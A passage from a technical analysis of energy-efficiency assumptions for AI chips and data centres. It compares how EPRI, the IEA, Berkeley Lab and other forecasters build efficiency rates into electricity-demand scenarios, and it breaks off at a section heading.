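The server and cluster figures come from EPRI, which also reports that large training runs typically reach 30 to 40 percent of peak speed. EPRI checks the 1,500 watts against a site of the AI company xAI that draws 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, so the figure may already include some cooling. If it does, the last two efficiencies should be up to 15 percent higher. The PUE is the 2024 average for US facilities with AI equipment, estimated by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the June 2026 update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley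 Lab).

The 76 percent comes from *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which combined measurements of an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from similar servers. Each server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts. The Brookhaven server drew 8.4 kilowatts in a stress test of all its processors, and no training run averaged more than 7.8 kilowatts. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27 to 37 percent.

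### Losses with a floor

Transistors and chip designs can keep improving for many years, but each of the other links has a limit.

| Link | Recent value | Limit | Largest possible gain | Gain spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server and network overhead | 1,500 W for a 700 W chip | 700 W | 2.1 times | 7.9% a year |
| PUE of AI facilities | 1.145 | 1 | 1.15 times | 1.4% a year |
| Utilisation during training | 40% | 100% | 2.5 times | 9.6% a year |

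No operator can reach these limits, because chips need servers and some cooling. Actual gains will be smaller, and each operator can make them only once.

Server overhead has hardly changed between recent generations. An H100 server's rated power is 1.82 times that of its chips, and a B200 server's is 1.79 times. Nvidia's planned Rubin site would draw 2,500 watts per 1,800-watt chip, a ratio of 1.39, compared with 1,500 watts per 700-watt chip, or 2.14, for the H100. Over four years, that drop would add about 11 percent a year to the chips' own efficiency gains. But both Rubin figures are planning assumptions, and removing all the remaining overhead would improve efficiency by only another factor of 1.39.

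PUE has even less room to improve. Smith and colleagues expect the average for AI facilities to fall only from 1.145 in 2024 to 1.136 in 2030, which would raise efficiency by 0.1 percent a year. They expect the average for all US data centres to fall from 1.45 to 1.36 over the same period, a gain of 1.1 percent a year. Much of that fall comes from servers moving into more efficient types of buildings, so the national trend is a poor guide to AI facilities.

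Utilisation during training could in theory improve the most, but EPRI found no clear trend over time. Engineers keep improving their software, but larger clusters make communication between chips harder. EPRI holds all three links constant in its forecast for lack of evidence that they will change.

### The trend in leading AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that peak speed per watt for whole sites rose 34 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 25 to 43 percent. The estimate covers 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. The interval includes the 27 percent a year for Nvidia's chips from the V100 to the B200, so the two results are compatible. The study divides peak speed by peak power, so it does not measure utilisation.

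Owners had published power figures for only 15 percent of the machines in the full dataset. The researchers estimated the rest with a formula:

power = rated power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

xAI's Colossus has 200,000 chips of 700 watts each. Multiplying their combined power by 2.03, to cover other processors, network switches and storage, and then by a PUE of 1.10 gives 313 megawatts. The factor of 2.03 is based on the specifications of Nvidia's H100 server, although that server's rated power alone would give 1.82.

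They also had to estimate PUE. A 2024 Berkeley Lab report put AI facilities at 1.14 in 2023, 0.29 below the national average, so the researchers subtracted 0.29 from the average in every other year. Their estimate falls from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. This decline accounts for only 1.7 of the 34 percent a year. It is probably overstated, because Smith and colleagues now put the 2024 figure at 1.145, higher than the 1.12 this method gives.

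The study concludes that nearly all the gain came from new chips. That is plausible, but for machines with estimated power the method allows no other result, apart from the small change in PUE, because it uses the same factor of 2.03 for every machine and year. If networks took a growing share of power as clusters grew, real efficiency rose more slowly than the fit suggests. The reported correlation of 0.97 between estimated and published power is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because when machines differ greatly in size, the correlation can be high even if individual estimates are far off.

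Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, shows how much the power figure can matter. It had 27,648 V100s and, according to the study, needed 13 megawatts, whereas the formula would have given 20.5. From Summit in January 2019 to Colossus in March 2025, efficiency rose by 16 percent a year using the study's figure for Summit and 24 percent using the formula's. Both rates are below the fitted 34 percent, so the fitted rate depends heavily on the machines in between. Two machines are too few to replace the fit, but they are a reason to take the lower part of its interval seriously.

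### Berkeley Lab's figures for AI servers

To get from peak power to annual electricity use, a forecaster needs to know how heavily servers are used, how much power they draw while idle and how long they last. The table lists the values in Berkeley Lab's June 2026 update.

| Parameter | Main value | Range tested | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle power | 20% of rated power | 20–30% | one measured H100 server |
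| Power while working | 70% of rated power | none | measured training runs |
| Utilisation, training | 80% | 75–85% | expert opinion |
| Utilisation, inference | 20% in 2030 | 20–30% | expert opinion |
| Lifetime | 5 years | 4–5.5 years | market research |

The 70 percent figure comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024). Measured training runs averaged 74 percent of rated power, and the laboratory chose a slightly lower value because some work doesn't keep the chips fully busy.

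The idle figure of 20 percent is based on Brookhaven's server, which drew 1.8 kilowatts when idle, or 18 percent of its rated power. Industry experts told the Berkeley researchers that idle power could reach 50 percent in data centres that must answer users quickly, because operators change power settings to keep servers ready. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported the 20 percent figure, but couldn't say whether it holds once customers manage the servers themselves.

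The evidence on utilisation is weaker, since the researchers had almost no measurements. In 2024 they assumed 40 percent for inference. Several experts then told them the true figure was much lower, because companies buy enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many underused at other times. The new value follows the laboratory's assumption for ordinary servers in companies' own data centres.

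Reports conflict on how long accelerators last. Smith and colleagues cite a news article in which an unnamed Google architect expected data-centre GPUs to last only one to three years. Other reports describe accelerators in use for more than five years. The researchers' five-year estimate is an average for all accelerators, so it can be right even if some fail early.

Berkeley Lab's 80 percent for training and EPRI's 30 to 40 percent measure different things. Berkeley Lab counts a server as almost fully utilised whenever it is actively training, while EPRI compares the operations done during training with the chip's peak speed. A server that trains 80 percent of the time at 40 percent of peak speed does 32 percent of the operations it could do in a year. Treating the 80 percent as a share of peak speed would overstate its output 2.5-fold.

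### How low utilisation raises energy per operation

If a server works for a share u of the year and idles for the rest, Berkeley Lab's values give an average power of 0.70u + 0.20(1 − u), as a share of rated power. Useful work is proportional to u, so energy per useful operation is proportional to

0.70 + 0.20 × (1 − u)/u

The second term is idle energy per operation, which rises as utilisation falls. The table sets energy per operation to 1 for a training server at 80 percent utilisation and 20 percent idle power.

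| Utilisation | Idle power 20% of rated | Idle power 30% of rated |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 40% | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| 30% | 1.56 | 1.87 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.53 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 4.53 |

An inference server at 20 percent utilisation therefore uses twice as much energy per operation as a training server with the same chips, and it uses 53 percent of its electricity while idle. Berkeley Lab's high-energy case for inference raises both idle power and utilisation to 30 percent. The server then draws 40 percent more power on average but does 50 percent more work, so energy per operation falls by 7 percent.

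Either raising utilisation from 20 to 100 percent or eliminating idle power would make such a server 2.1 times as efficient. An operator can't get both gains, because both changes remove the same waste.

A shift from training to inference can lower the annual efficiency gain even if no server becomes less efficient. Smith and colleagues assume that training's share of AI server power falls from about 35 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2030. With inference utilisation fixed at 20 percent, average utilisation falls from 41 to 32 percent and energy per operation rises by 14 percent. That lowers efficiency by about 2 percent a year, so a 30 percent annual chip gain would become 27 percent.

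Two of Brookhaven's training runs show how much energy poor utilisation can waste. In the first, the server trained an image classifier in small batches, which kept its GPUs only 36 percent busy. It still drew 4.6 kilowatts, 45 percent of its rated power, and used 123 kilowatt-hours in 26.8 hours. With batches eight times as large, it drew 5.8 kilowatts but finished in 5.25 hours and used only 30 kilowatt-hours.

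Recent measurements suggest that 20 percent may be too low for the idle power of inference servers. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. GPUs that answered live requests had a program loaded but almost no activity for 61 percent of their running time, and used 48 percent of their energy in that state. They therefore drew 59 percent as much power while waiting as while working, compared with the 29 percent that Berkeley Lab's values imply. The cluster's GPUs are mostly smaller than an H100, and the measurements exclude the rest of the server, so the ratio may differ in a commercial data centre.

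In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) explains part of this waiting power. On four types of Nvidia GPU, a program that is open but has nothing to compute keeps the clock at full speed, which adds 26 to 67 watts per GPU. A setting in Nvidia's driver removed nearly all of the extra power, with no measurable delay on the H100 and A100. In a node with four H100s, the extra power was about 52 watts per GPU. If Brookhaven measured its server with no program loaded, adding 52 watts for each of its eight GPUs would raise idle power from 18 to about 22 percent, still well below the 50 percent some experts suggested.

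Operators can also reduce idling by sending requests to fewer GPUs, so the others get none. In a test by Lei and colleagues, this cut energy use by 44 percent with nearly the same average utilisation. But the 95th-percentile response time rose by 80 percent or more, which would be too large an increase for many services.

### Old and new chips in the installed base

A data-centre operator runs chips of several ages. Berkeley Lab models this by adding each year's shipments to the installed base and removing chips that have reached the end of their assumed lifetime. The same method shows how older chips affect the annual rate of efficiency gain.

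Suppose that the total power of newly shipped chips grows by 50 percent a year, that new chips are 30 percent more efficient each year, and that all chips run equally hard for five years. (EPRI expects AI power capacity to grow somewhat faster, by 60 to 70 percent a year through 2030.) The installed base then looks like this:

| Age of chips | Share of power | Efficiency relative to newest |
|---|---|---|
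| New | 38% | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 26% | 0.77 |
| 2 years | 17% | 0.59 |
| 3 years | 11% | 0.46 |
| 4 years | 8% | 0.35 |

Multiplying each share by its efficiency and adding the results gives 0.76, so the installed base is 24 percent less efficient than the newest chips, or about one year behind them. The shares must be of power, not chip count, because efficiency is total computation divided by total energy.

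A year later every group of chips is 30 percent more efficient than the group of the same age was before, and the shares of power are unchanged. The average therefore also rises by 30 percent. In general, with shipped power growing at rate g, chip efficiency at rate r and a lifetime of L years,

installed base / newest chips = Σ [(1 + g)(1 + r)]^(−k) / Σ (1 + g)^(−k)

where both sums run from k = 0 to L − 1. The year doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the gap is constant as long as g, r and L are. With a lifetime of four years instead of five, the gap would be 21 percent. With no growth in shipments it would be 37 percent, because old chips would make up more of the total. In both cases efficiency would still rise by 30 percent a year.

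Old chips lower the efficiency of data centres, but they affect how fast that efficiency grows only while shipments, lifetimes or chip gains are changing. It is therefore a mistake to forecast a lower rate merely because data centres contain old chips.

The next table shows the transition if the annual gain in new chips falls from 30 to 10 percent after year 0.

| Year | Gain in new chips | Gain in installed base | Installed base below newest chips |
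|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30.0% | 24% |
| 1 | 10% | 19.9% | 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 15.1% | 13% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 11% |
| 4 | 10% | 11.0% | 11% |
| 5 | 10% | 10.0% | 11% |

During the slowdown, the installed base improves faster than the newest chips because operators are still replacing chips from the years of rapid progress. Over the five years, the installed base's efficiency rises by an average of 14 percent a year, compared with 10 percent for new chips. Applying the 10 percent rate to the installed base would underestimate its efficiency in year 5 by 15 percent.

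Slower growth in shipments has the opposite effect. If new chips keep improving by 30 percent a year but shipped power stops growing after year 0, the installed base improves by only 23 to 26 percent a year for four years, then by 30 percent again. This justifies a rate near 25 percent, but only temporarily. If chips still improved by 30 percent a year, companies would almost have to stop buying them for the rate to fall to about 5 percent. In a year with no shipments, efficiency would still rise by 4 percent because the oldest chips would retire.

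## Finding the efficiency assumption in an electricity scenario

Some scenarios of AI's electricity use rely heavily on an annual efficiency gain for chips, while others don't need one. This depends on whether the forecaster starts from the amount of computation, the number of chips or the growth of the economy.

### Where the rate enters

| Starting point | How the forecaster calculates electricity | What happens if chips improve more slowly |
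|---|---|---|
| Computation | operations ÷ operations per joule | electricity use is higher |
| Chip shipments | chips in use × power per chip × average load × PUE | electricity use is the same, but chips do less computation |
| The economy | demand for AI services, based on incomes and prices × energy per operation | electricity use is higher, though costlier computing lowers demand a little |

Berkeley Lab's June 2026 update starts from shipments. The IEA (2025) adopted the laboratory's method for its report *Energy and AI*, using industry projections of server shipments up to 2028 and continuing the trend after that. In its central scenario, the Base Case, the power capacity of servers with AI chips grows almost fivefold from 2024 to 2030, or about 30 percent a year, and their electricity use also grows by 30 percent a year. The IEA splits the growth in data-centre electricity into the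 number of servers, their wattage, utilisation and idle power, other computing equipment, and infrastructure, with no separate term for computation per joule.

The efficiency of the chips still determines how much computation the electricity provides. If the installed base improved by 5 percent a year, fivefold growth in power capacity would give 6.7 times as much computation in 2030 as in 2024. At 25 percent a year it would give 19 times as much, and at 40 percent 38 times. The electricity forecast would be the same in all three cases. Reducing the IEA's total to allow for better chips would therefore be a mistake, because the total already includes the chips' expected power.

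Shipment models have hidden assumptions too, including one about the power of future chips. EPRI cites an estimate that AI chip production could grow by up to 70 percent a year, which the research organisation RAND used as the growth rate of AI's power demand. The two rates are equal only if power per chip stays constant, but the rated power of Nvidia's main chips has been rising. The companies forecasting shipments must also assume how much computing customers will want, and efficiency could affect that. Industry forecasts cover only three to five years, so beyond that a shipment model is extrapolating.

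Physical shortages make the method more reliable in the near term. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI*, the 2026 follow-up to its earlier report, the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year through 2027. If supply limits how many watts of equipment companies can install, more efficient chips will mostly increase computation rather than reduce electricity use.

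When a document gives growth figures for both computation and electricity, a reader can calculate the rate even if the document doesn't state it:

implied annual rate = (yearly growth factor of computation / yearly growth factor of electricity) − 1

For example, EPRI reports that the speed of the largest AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year and their power capacity 1.95-fold, which implies an efficiency gain of 28 percent a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found 34 percent by fitting efficiency directly. The difference shows how much two rounded growth figures can shift the result.

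### EPRI's 33 and 52 percent

Epoch AI prepared EPRI's forecast of the peak power needed to train the largest AI models. The forecast starts from the amount of computation and uses two annual rates of efficiency gain. The first, 33 percent, is the average of Epoch AI's two trends. The second, 52 percent, adds the one-time doubling from 8-bit training, spread over five years (1.33 × 2^(1/5) = 1.53, which EPRI gives as 1.52). EPRI calls them plausible reference scenarios, not limits on what could happen.

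The forecast also assumes that training computation grows 4.2-fold a year and that training runs get 10 to 20 percent longer each year. EPRI drew values for all three factors at random many times and combined them. The median growth in power is 2.6-fold a year, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold. The largest training run would then need 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

The next table shows how the result changes when only the efficiency rate varies. It starts from roughly 80 megawatts, the value of EPRI's trend line at the beginning of 2025, and assumes that runs get 15 percent longer each year.

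| Annual efficiency gain | Yearly growth in power | Power of the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2.40-fold | 6 GW |
| 33% | 2.75-fold | 12 GW |
| 25% | 2.92-fold | 17 GW |
| 10% | 3.32-fold | 32 GW |
| 5% | 3.48-fold | 41 GW |

At 25 percent, the forecast is just above the top of EPRI's range. At 5 percent, a single training run would need about twice the roughly 20 GW that EPRI estimates all US data centres drew on average in 2023. It is hard to believe that anyone would build that much capacity for one run by 2030. If chips improved that slowly, developers would more likely do less computation than the trend suggests. A forecaster who lowers the efficiency rate in this kind of model should therefore check whether the growth in computation is still possible.

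EPRI uses a different rate, 40 percent a year, for one of its estimates of AI's total power demand. The computing power of all installed Nvidia chips has grown 2.3-fold a year, and dividing that by 1.4 gives power growth of 64 percent a year. At that pace, demand would rise from 10 GW worldwide in 2025 to about 120 GW in 2030. Using the training forecast's 33 percent instead would give about 155 GW, and using 25 percent would give about 210 GW.

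The efficiency assumption is harder to spot in EPRI's estimates based on spending. EPRI assumes that each dollar invested in AI data centres will keep buying the same number of watts, because computation per watt grows by 40 percent a year and computation per dollar by 30 percent, so the two roughly cancel. But at those rates, watts per dollar would change by a factor of 1.3/1.4 each year, a fall of 7 percent a year or 31 percent over five years. If computation per watt grew by 25 percent a year instead, watts per dollar would rise by 22 percent over five years, and at 5 percent a year they would almost triple.

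### The IEA's Base and High Efficiency cases

In 2025, the IEA published four cases for electricity use by the world's data centres. In the Base Case, they use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. They use 1,260 TWh in the Lift-Off Case, where companies adopt AI faster; 800 TWh in the High Efficiency Case; and 670 TWh in the Headwinds Case, where adoption is slower and shortages are worse.

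The chapters that present these cases give no annual efficiency gain for AI chips. According to them, the Base Case includes continued improvements in hardware, but servers with AI chips may have little left to gain from higher utilisation or lower idle power. They quantify efficiency gains only for buildings, where average PUE falls from 1.41 to 1.29 by 2030. This saves around 90 TWh and amounts to a gain of 1.5 percent a year.

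The High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for AI and digital services as the Base Case, so the ratio of their electricity totals shows the difference in data centre efficiency. In 2030, data centres in the High Efficiency Case are 18 percent more efficient (945/800 = 1.18). Spread over six years, that adds 2.8 percent a year to whatever efficiency gain the Base Case assumes.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a web summary of the same cases, puts 2035 demand at around 970 TWh in the High Efficiency Case and just over 1,700 TWh in the Lift-Off Case. The Lift-Off figure is about 45 percent above the Base Case, so the Base Case must be near 1,190 TWh. The High Efficiency Case's extra efficiency over the Base Case then works out at a little under 2 percent a year over eleven years. Part of that comes from a lower PUE (1.13, against 1.21 in the Base Case), which leaves only about 1.2 percent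 a year for everything else, including better software, smaller AI models and more specialised chips.

These small percentages are differences between two cases and don't measure how fast chips improve in either. If AI chips gained 30 percent a year in the Base Case, an extra 1.2 percent would raise the gain to about 32 percent. The percentages are also averages for all data centres, including conventional servers, so the difference for AI chips alone could be larger.

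The IEA's 2026 update hardly changes the total for 2030, of which AI-focused data centres account for around 465 TWh. It projects that yearly shipments of AI chips will grow 2.2-fold from 2025 to 2030, and that companies will be adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year by then. The High Efficiency Case still assumes the same demand as the Base Case, but the update's examples for it are smaller models, more efficient models and a shift of some work to users' own devices, rather than better chips.

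The IEA reports in its update that the energy efficiency of leading AI processors improved by roughly 30 to 40 percent a year over the past decade, though gains have been uneven and are gradually slowing. Its graph starts in 2016 with Nvidia's P100, so the trend includes the one-time jump from matrix circuits in 2017. The IEA writes that its projections include "substantial improvements in energy efficiency" but gives no rate. It presents the 30 to 40 percent figure only as history, so it would be wrong to cite it as the IEA's assumption for the future.

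The same report includes a much higher figure that is even easier to misuse. Google reported a 33-fold fall in the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini models over the twelve months to May 2025. This reflects changes to the models and software as well as the chips, and it covers only one kind of request, which may account for little of data centres' electricity use. The IEA calculates that 10 billion requests a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1 percent of what data centres use. Most of the electricity must go to other work, such as training, video and AI agents, for which companies have published far less data. A forecaster who started from requests would miss most of the demand, which is a good reason to start from shipments.

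### The 70 percent in Total Energy Model 4.0

*Total Energy Model 4.0* (Wu and Brocklehurst, 2025) uses the highest rate in any of these scenarios. It is a report for EDNA, an intergovernmental programme on the efficiency of connected devices. Its model starts from chip sales but converts them into computation, so unlike the IEA's model, it needs an efficiency rate. The model multiplies the number of AI chips sold by a performance score to get computing capacity, divides that by efficiency to get power, adds 25 percent for storage and networks, and multiplies the result by PUE.

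For AI, Wu and Brocklehurst assume that efficiency improves by 70 percent a year and that chips last four years. They extrapolate sales from the growth between 2019 and 2023, when shipments rose from 0.55 million chips to 6.3 million. In the resulting scenario, all data centres use 2,510 TWh in 2030, including 2,170 TWh for AI. The model has no limits on the supply of chips, money or electricity, and they describe the outcome as a hypothetical case in a "fictional world" rather than a prediction.

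The 70 percent comes from MLPerf benchmark results. Few of the results included power measurements, and Wu and Brocklehurst left out some of those, including those for an efficient chip from 2020 that sold poorly. They found roughly a tenfold improvement over a few years, while Tschand and colleagues had found close to a thousandfold improvement in the same data. Wu and Brocklehurst suggest that the difference may come from how each team made different tests comparable. The rate is not well established, since the two teams' results differ by about a hundredfold.

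Wu and Brocklehurst find some support for their rate of 70 percent a year in the 16-bit trend that Coroamă and colleagues calculated from datasheets, which they consider close to their own. But that trend is 49 percent a year, and the difference compounds, so that at 49 percent from 2024 onwards AI would use about 4,800 TWh in 2030 instead of 2,170. Wu and Brocklehurst also argue that datasheet speeds overstate real gains, because software, memory and networks slow chips down. Yet their benchmark gives a higher rate than the datasheets do, probably because benchmark results improve with better software as well as better chips, which they mention as a complication. The 70 percent therefore covers chips and software together, and a forecaster who applied it to chips alone and then added software gains would count the software twice.

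The report's percentages need careful reading. It says that AI computing capacity grows by 283 percent a year, which would normally mean a 3.83-fold rise. However, AI's electricity use in the model grows from 56 TWh in 2023 to 2,170 in 2030, or 1.69-fold a year. The formula for the implied rate then gives two possible answers:

- if capacity grows 3.83-fold a year, efficiency improves by 127 percent a year;
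- if capacity grows 2.83-fold a year, efficiency improves by 68 percent a year.

Only the second answer fits the stated 70 percent, so "283 percent" must mean that each year's capacity is 283 percent of the previous year's, while "70 percent" means a 70 percent increase.

The same problem affects the sensitivity test, in which AI efficiency improves by "200 percent" a year and total electricity use in 2030 falls from 2,510 to 1,200 TWh. If efficiency tripled every year from 2024, AI's share would shrink about 30-fold and the total would be around 430 TWh. If it doubled every year, the total would be about 1,170 TWh, close to the published result. The test therefore almost certainly uses a gain of 100 percent a year, half the rate that appears in the table.

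| Change to the base assumptions | Electricity use of all data centres in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 2,510 TWh |
| AI efficiency doubles each year | 1,200 TWh |
| AI computing capacity grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.83-fold | 400 TWh |
| AI chips last 5.7 years instead of 4 | 3,600 TWh |
| Conventional servers improve by 3% a year instead of 18–23% | 2,900 TWh |

An efficiency gain of 5 to 25 percent a year would give implausible results in this model unless the growth in computing capacity changed too. Even if efficiency improved by 25 percent a year from 2024, AI would use about 14,000 TWh in 2030, more than 40 percent of the world's electricity.

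### Rates for conventional servers and cloud data centres

The 18 to 23 percent in the last row of the table is for conventional servers without AI chips. Wu and Brocklehurst calculated it from the SERT benchmark, giving more weight to the servers that sell best. They found that the yearly gain was 6 to 8 percent in 2020 and 18 to 23 percent in 2023, depending on the type of data centre. Their rates for conventional servers thus span nearly the whole range of 5 to 25 percent within four years.

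They also discuss a 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres will use 1,150 TWh in 2030, including 500 TWh for AI. By their reading, Goldman Sachs assumes that cloud and hyperscale data centres become only about 2 percent more efficient each year, compared with about 17 percent in their own model. (Hyperscale data centres are the very large sites of companies such as Google and Amazon.) The 2 percent rate applies to computing other than AI, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a pessimistic assumption about AI chips.

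Goldman Sachs based its AI forecast mainly on how many servers the industry can supply, and gave less weight to a second forecast based on demand for computing. Wu and Brocklehurst point out that if supply were the only limit, less efficient chips would reduce the amount of computation without changing electricity use. The bank's AI forecast therefore depends mostly on shipments, although the bank also presents data on efficiency gains across successive chips.

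### A rate of "180% per decade"

The only rate for AI computing within the range of 5 to 25 percent comes from Kim and colleagues. They used the Global Change Analysis Model, a long-run model of economies, energy and climate, to run three main scenarios for the United States:

- In the baseline, energy per operation never changes. AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050.
- In the "Rapid" scenario, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, which is 34 percent a year.
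- In the "Slow" scenario, it improves by "roughly 180% per decade".

An increase of 180 percent literally means a 2.8-fold rise, or 10.8 percent a year. If the researchers meant that efficiency reaches 180 percent of its starting value, as in Wu and Brocklehurst's capacity figures, the rise is 1.8-fold, or 6.1 percent a year. The literal reading is more likely because the paper says performance "has increased by" this amount. Both rates are within the range of 5 to 25 percent.

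Kim and colleagues describe the effect on demand mostly in words and graphs. The Rapid scenario lowers electricity use to levels they call implausibly low, so they treat it only as a stress test. The Slow scenario reduces electricity use less. The next table gives a rough estimate of what the rates would do on their own, calculated by dividing the baseline's electricity use by the efficiency gained since 2023 while keeping computation the same.

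| Scenario | Annual rate | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 420 TWh | 830 TWh |
| Slow, as a 1.8-fold rise per decade | 6.1% | 280 TWh | 170 TWh |
| Slow, as a 2.8-fold rise per decade | 10.8% | 200 TWh | 50 TWh |
| Rapid until 2035, then constant | 34% | 50 TWh | 20 TWh |

The model's own results should be somewhat higher, because more efficient chips make computing cheaper, so people use more of it. Even so, the two readings of "180%" differ by a factor of more than three in 2050.

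All the scenarios with improving efficiency give very low figures because the baseline's computation grows slowly. The baseline holds energy per operation fixed, so computation grows at the same rate as electricity use, 3.5 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. But EPRI reports that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips grew 2.3-fold a year. Kim and colleagues chose the baseline to agree with other near-term forecasts of US electricity use. Those forecasts generally account for improvements in chips, at least through the power of the equipment that companies are expected to install. Reducing the baseline by a further 11 or 34 percent a year therefore probably counts much of the same progress twice. The scenarios are more useful for showing how sensitive demand is to efficiency than for predicting demand, and the researchers present them that way.

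The evidence for the Slow rate is weak. The paper attributes it to the performance of Nvidia's chips, but their 16-bit efficiency rose by 27 percent a year from the V100 to the B200, or 11-fold per decade at that pace, and their speed rose even faster. The Rapid rate has better support because it matches the 34 percent a year for leading AI supercomputers. Energy per operation in the model also includes overheads such as cooling, while the stated basis for the Slow rate is chips alone.

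Kim and colleagues give a stronger reason to consider how long progress lasts. In the Rapid scenario, efficiency rises 35-fold by 2035 and then stops improving. At 10.8 percent a year, the Slow scenario would not reach that level until about 2057. Over a period that long, a forecaster has to decide when progress will end as well as how fast it is now.

Income matters about as much as efficiency. In the baseline, a 1 percent rise in income raises demand for AI computing by 2.5 percent. Raising that response to 3.5 percent made mid-century electricity use about 150 percent higher. Lowering the efficiency gain from 10.8 to about 7 percent a year would have a similar effect by 2050. Changing how strongly demand responds to prices changed electricity use by no more than 5 percent.

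### The assumptions side by side

The table converts each assumption into an annual rate of efficiency gain. "Not stated" means that the forecaster gives no rate alongside the scenario.

| Scenario | What improves | Boundary | Period | Annual rate | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, training, lower rate | peak operations per joule | chip | 2025–2030 | 33% | average of two Epoch AI trends |
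| EPRI, training, higher rate | the same, with a switch to 8-bit training | chip | 2025–2030 | 52% | the same, plus one doubling from datasheets |
| EPRI, all installed AI chips | computing power per watt | chip | 2025–2030 | 40% | Epoch AI's trend for leading chips |
| IEA, Base Case | hardware and cooling | data centre | 2024–2035 | not stated | shipment forecasts |
| IEA, High Efficiency Case | software, hardware and cooling | data centre | 2024–2035 | not stated; about 2% above the Base Case | none for a rate |
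| Wu and Brocklehurst, AI | benchmark results per joule | server | from 2024 | 70% | MLPerf inference tests |
| Wu and Brocklehurst, AI, sensitivity test | the same | server | from 2024 | 100%, printed as 200% | other analysis of MLPerf data |
| Wu and Brocklehurst, conventional servers | benchmark results per joule | server | from 2024 | 18–23% | SERT tests |
| Goldman Sachs, computing other than AI | data-centre efficiency | cloud and hyperscale sites | to 2030 | about 2% | the bank's data on past gains |
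| Kim and colleagues, baseline | energy per operation | data centre | to 2050 | 0% | none; a reference case |
| Kim and colleagues, Rapid | energy per operation | data centre | to 2035 | 34% | trend for AI accelerators |
| Kim and colleagues, Slow | energy per operation | data centre | to 2050 | 10.8% or 6.1% | performance of Nvidia's chips |

The rates measure different things, so they can't be averaged. The 70 percent rate includes software, the 52 percent rate includes a change of number format that can happen only once, and Goldman Sachs's 2 percent rate excludes AI.

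### Where 5 to 25 percent could come from

None of the scenarios in the table gives a range of 5 to 25 percent a year for AI chips, and no single study appears to. The range seems to loosely describe separate assumptions, so a forecaster who uses it can't cite a source for it and needs a reason for the particular rate they choose.

A forecaster can arrive at a rate between 5 and 25 percent a year in several ways, most directly by using the rates for conventional servers, which Wu and Brocklehurst put at 6 to 23 percent over recent years. Those rates would be reasonable for a forecast of all data centres in which AI plays a small part, but much less so for AI-focused sites, which use almost half of all data-centre electricity by 2030 in the IEA's Base Case.

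A forecaster could also arrive at a rate between 5 and 25 percent by mistaking the period that a percentage covers. Epoch AI's trend for leading chips is an efficiency gain of 40 percent a year. Someone who copied it as a 40 percent gain over three years would get 12 percent a year, and someone who copied it as a 40 percent fall in energy use over three years would get an efficiency gain of 19 percent a year. Both results look like cautious estimates, but neither has any basis in the data. The error grows with time. After ten years, chips would be 5.7 times as efficient as today's at 19 percent a year, but 29 times as efficient at 40 percent.

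## Choosing a rate for a forecast and testing it

A trend fitted to AI chips released by 2020 would have predicted the 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's H100 and B200 to within 10 percent, but only if the analyst had left out the one-time jump of 2017. Trends that included one-time gains would have been up to 16 times too high by 2026. This supports choosing a rate in four steps:

1. Match the rate to the unit in which the forecast counts computation.
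2. Separate gains that can recur every year from gains that can happen only once.
3. Set a path of yearly rates instead of one constant.
4. Apply the same method to older chips and compare its predictions with the chips that followed.

### Matching the rate to the computation

A forecast that counts 16-bit operations needs a fixed-format rate. One that counts operations in whatever format customers use needs a best-format rate, reduced to account for customers who haven't switched to that format. If the forecast counts tokens, the rate should come from tests with models and response times similar to those in the forecast.

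Mixing these units causes large errors. Suppose an operator replaces every H100 with an HGX B200 and runs the new chips equally hard. Rated power per chip rises from 700 to 1,000 watts, so electricity use rises 1.43-fold. The table shows what a forecaster would calculate by dividing growth in computation by the gain in efficiency.

| Format used for computation | Format used for efficiency | Growth in computation | Gain in efficiency | Calculated growth in electricity |
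|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 2.27 times | 1.59 times | 1.43 times |
| Best | Best | 4.55 times | 3.18 times | 1.43 times |
| Best | 16-bit | 4.55 times | 1.59 times | 2.86 times |
| 16-bit | Best | 2.27 times | 3.18 times | 0.71 times |

In the second row, the change of format raises both computation and efficiency, and the two effects cancel, as they should. A forecaster who treats the same change as both extra output and a saving counts it twice. The B200s can do 4.55 times as many operations for 1.43 times the electricity, or the same number of operations for 0.31 times the electricity. A forecast of 4.55 times as many operations for 0.31 times the electricity assumes a 14-fold efficiency gain, but the datasheets support a 3.2-fold gain.

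EPRI warns that developers who switch to lower-precision training may do more training, in which case power demand would not fall. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much of the efficiency gain will go to extra computation before subtracting any electricity from the forecast.

### One-off gains from number formats

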